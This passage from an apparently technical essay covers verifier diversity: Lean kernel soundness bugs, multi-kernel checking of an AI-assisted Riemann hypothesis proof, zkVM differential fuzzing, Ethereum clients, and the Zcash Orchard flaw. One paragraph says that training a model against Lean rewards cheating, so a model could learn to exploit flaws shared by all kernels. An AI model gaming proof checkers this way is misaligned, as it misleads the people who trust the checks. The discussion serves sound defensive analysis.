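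Lean's developers fixed several more flaws over the next few weeks. Lean's notes for 10 August list another flaw that affected comparator users unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three flaws, including the counter overflow. The table shows how a second checker would have handled each flaw.

| Flaw in the official kernel | Fixed | nanoda | Other checkers |
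|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz case) | 28 July | The current version caught it, but a week-old one didn't | lean4lean had the same flaw |
| Failure to recognise that some types may be propositions | By 10 August | Caught it | Not reported |
| Equality test whose answer depended on earlier questions | 21 August | Caught both known exploits | lean-inductive-models caught both |
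| Skipped safeguard when the kernel couldn't tell whether a type was a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the false proof | lean4lean is believed not to have the flaw |
| Overflow of the reference counter | 21 August | Unaffected | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The equality flaw was a subtle mistake in how the official kernel stored successful comparisons. The kernel's test sometimes failed to recognise that two expressions were equal, which is safe. But the kernel put expressions that passed the test into groups, so if it had found that A = B and B = C, it accepted A = C even when a direct test of A and C would have failed. According to Lean, an OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this. Recording only the pairs that had passed fixed the flaw.

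The tool in the fourth column, lean-inductive-models, is an example of the different methods Littlewood and Miller had in mind. It tries to translate complicated data types into simpler ones and check those, instead of repeating the official kernel's treatment of them.

In the table, nanoda shared one of the five flaws. Five flaws are too few to estimate how often failures are shared, particularly since the searchers concentrated on the official kernel. But if 20% of failures were shared, the earlier floor would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. A second checker clearly helps, although the earlier guess that 5% of failures are shared may be optimistic.

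Independent verifiers also need to run separately. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a flaw that could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as Lean's kernel, so Comparator users were safe. Similarly, three verifiers on one computer would all be exposed to an attack that takes over that computer.

### Several kernels and one enormous proof

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was a Lean library of more than 17 million lines, too long for any person to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, certified it a day later. They used the official kernel, third-party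 checkers in other languages, and two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

Checking took only about 28 minutes with nanoda and just over three with con-leche, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). lean4lean at first failed to finish five of the 175,187 modules because they reached its step limit. All five passed once Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised the limit. This false reject had an obvious and harmless cause. A treaty's dispute rule should make such cases equally easy to resolve, for instance by fixing in advance how far anyone may raise a limit.

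Agreement between the kernels shows only that the library proves its stated theorems, not that those theorems state the Riemann hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describes a separate check that the statement matched the accepted mathematical definition, and two comparison tools that matched the five main theorems to their declared statements. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the result as an extra axiom.

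People who know these tools well disagree about how long the defences will last. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof will pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects that one will. AI companies can use Lean to mark a model's answers during training, and such training tends to reward cheating whenever it works. Adding kernels makes cheating harder, but a model rewarded for passing all of them would also learn to exploit any mistake they share.

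Thomas expects the experts to win, partly because Lean offers many other ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, if someone writes the invalid type from the Collatz case as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Thomas also suggests that a varied enough set of kernels might make a combined attack intractable. The Collatz case is evidence against relying on two kernels, but it provides little evidence about relying on five.

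Lean FRO, which develops Lean, intends to make extra checking routine. Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean.

### Using disagreements to find bugs

Having several implementations helps developers find bugs before anyone relies on their votes. Developers can give them all the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, a method called differential fuzzing. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that does this for zkVMs by running the same program on several of them and on Spike, a trusted simulator of a RISC-V processor. The tool found seven bugs across SP1, Pico and OpenVM.

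One of the bugs involved a register called x0, which always holds zero. A program may add 7 and 3 and send the result to x0, and the processor should discard the 10. But in SP1 and Pico, one part of the circuit required the result to be 10 while another required it to be 0. No witness could satisfy both, so an honest prover couldn't prove a valid program.

Two separate products had made the same mistake, and three shared another. When a program jumps to an address that isn't a multiple of four, the processor should stop with an error, but SP1, Pico and OpenVM all carried on. Five zkVMs were in this part of the test, so a majority vote among their simulators would have chosen the wrong behaviour. Only a comparison with Spike could settle which behaviour was right. The effect on a vote is the same whether the teams copied code or overlooked the same line of the specification.

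In each of these cases, the proving or verification stage rejected the incorrect execution, so nobody obtained a false proof. Because honest runs don't expose missing constraints, zkvmBlast also simulates a cheating prover. It changes one value while the prover builds the witness, leaves the constraints unchanged, and sends the resulting proof to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier accepts the proof and the public output has changed, a constraint is missing.

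zkSecurity tested this method by using it to reproduce a known flaw in RISC Zero that let a prover forge the values a program reads from memory. Developers of AI circuits could do something similar by altering one activation at a time. They could also send damaged proofs to all n verifiers and investigate any proof that some accept and others reject. But random changes are unlikely to reveal a flaw like Orchard's.

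### Ethereum's experience

Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, has relied on independent implementations since 2015. Its nodes run programs called clients, which different teams write in different languages. Validators holding two-thirds of the money at stake must vote for a block before it becomes final, so a client used by less than a third of the stake can fail without stopping the network. In January 2024, a bug in the Nethermind client disabled about 8% of validators, and the others kept working.

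A failure on the test network Holesky in February 2025 was much worse. Three of the main clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had a wrong contract address in their settings. Most validators ran one of these three, so they followed an invalid chain, while the smaller clients Erigon and Reth rejected it. The network took about two weeks to recover. The teams had written their software independently, but independently written software can still share a wrong configuration value.

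Ethereum's developers now want validators to check zero-knowledge proofs instead of repeating every transaction. If validators relied on a single zkVM, a bug in it could let someone forge balances. A bug that blocks honest proofs could also let an attacker stop the network by sending a valid transaction that triggers it. In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation outlined a design in which each validator checks proofs from several zkVMs, each running a different client, so that both the circuit and the guest program vary. If validators need only k of the n proofs, the network can also keep running when one zkVM can't produce its proof.

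In the same year, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a more varied combination for networks built on top of Ethereum. The network accepts a result immediately if a zero-knowledge proof and a TEE agree. If they don't, an optimistic challenge process decides. An attacker would need to defeat two mechanisms that fail for very different reasons, such as a missing constraint and a stolen attestation key.

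The main objection to using several proof systems for AI is the computation that proving requires. Solberg's overhead of 41 to 50 times would roughly double with a second system of similar speed. The cost of Peigné-Lefebvre's sampled training proofs would rise from about $326,000 to $652,000, still under 1% of a $100 million run. Duplicate proofs therefore look affordable for training audits and benchmark scores, but not for everyday chatbot replies.

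The two systems would also have to use exactly the same arithmetic. If one rounds an activation to 0.75 and the other to 0.74, they are proving different computations, and an honest provider may be able to prove its reply in only one of the systems.

### Compilers and processors

Verifiers written in different programming languages can still share compiler code. The standard Rust compiler and Clang, a common compiler for C++, both use a set of components called LLVM to generate machine code, so a backdoor in LLVM could affect both a Rust verifier and a C++ verifier. Compiling one of them with GCC, which has its own code generator, would reduce this risk with little effort.

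A regulator could also apply Wheeler's double-compiling test to the compiler that builds each verifier. Wheeler applied the test to GCC and gave a formal argument for it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The test uses a second compiler, which can be slow and can even contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect the test in the same way as a backdoor in the first.

Running verifiers on different processors works well against design errors. For example, a verifier on a competitor's chip would have exposed the Pentium's faulty divisions. But two companies may use the same factory, licensed components or design software, and a backdoor added through any of these could reach both companies' chips. States that distrust each other have an advantage here, since each can choose a chip that the other had no part in making.

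AI could be another common cause of errors. If three teams ask the same language model to write their verifiers, it may misread the same paragraph of the specification each time. The verifiers would then be less independent than the teams' separate offices and languages suggest. The parties could require each team to record which tools it used.

### Why every verifier would have accepted a Zcash forgery

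None of these measures would have prevented a forgery in Zcash's Orchard pool, because the circuit had no constraint to stop the attacker in the earlier example from pairing the wrong key with a substitute base.

A Zcash verifier uses a verification key made from the circuit to check whether the prover knows values that satisfy that circuit. It doesn't check whether the payment obeys Zcash's rules as people understand them. The attacker knew values that satisfied the circuit, so the proof was valid and even a verifier without bugs had to accept it, but the statement it proved was weaker than the one the designers intended.

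Every correct verifier given the same key would have accepted the forgery, regardless of who wrote it or in what language. In the earlier formula, β is 1 for this kind of flaw, so the chance of a false accept is p for any number of verifiers. A verifier that rejected the forgery would have been faulty, and might well have rejected honest payments too. The real situation was close to this, because Zcash's two separately developed node programs, zcashd and Zebra, both used the same Orchard circuit.

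A second circuit, written by a team that worked only from Zcash's written rules, might have tied the base to the coin. The network would then have required two proofs for each payment, one for each circuit. The second circuit would have rejected the substitute base, so the attacker would have needed a different flaw there that worked for the same payment. Both proofs would also have had to refer to the same public values. Otherwise, the attacker could have forged one payment in the first circuit and attached an honest proof of another payment from the second.

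Two zkVMs have different circuits, but if both run Google's flawed guest program, both will correctly prove that it counted no Toffoli gates. Catching that mistake takes a second guest program, written separately from the same requirements. If the requirements themselves are wrong, both guest programs will contain the same mistake even if they implement the requirements perfectly. For example, if a rule limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations but lets the developer split the work into two runs, a second implementation won't close that loophole.

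Adding verifiers doesn't help detect undeclared computation either. They all receive the same proof about the same declared run, and that proof contains no information about chips in another country. Evidence of undeclared computation has to come from physical witnesses and inspections.

| Flaw | What would catch it | Does the developer need to make a second proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check in the verifier's code | A verifier that another team wrote from the specification | No |
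| Fault or backdoor in the verifier's processor | The same check on an unrelated processor | No |
| Backdoor from the verifier's compiler | An unrelated compiler, or Wheeler's test | No |
| Missing constraint in the circuit | A second circuit that another team wrote | Yes |
| Mistake in the guest program | A second guest program that another team wrote | Yes |
| Broken cryptographic assumption | A proof system that rests on a different assumption | Yes |
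| Wrong or incomplete statement | No diversity among verifiers or proofs | A second proof wouldn't help |
| Undeclared computation | No diversity among verifiers or proofs | A second proof wouldn't help |
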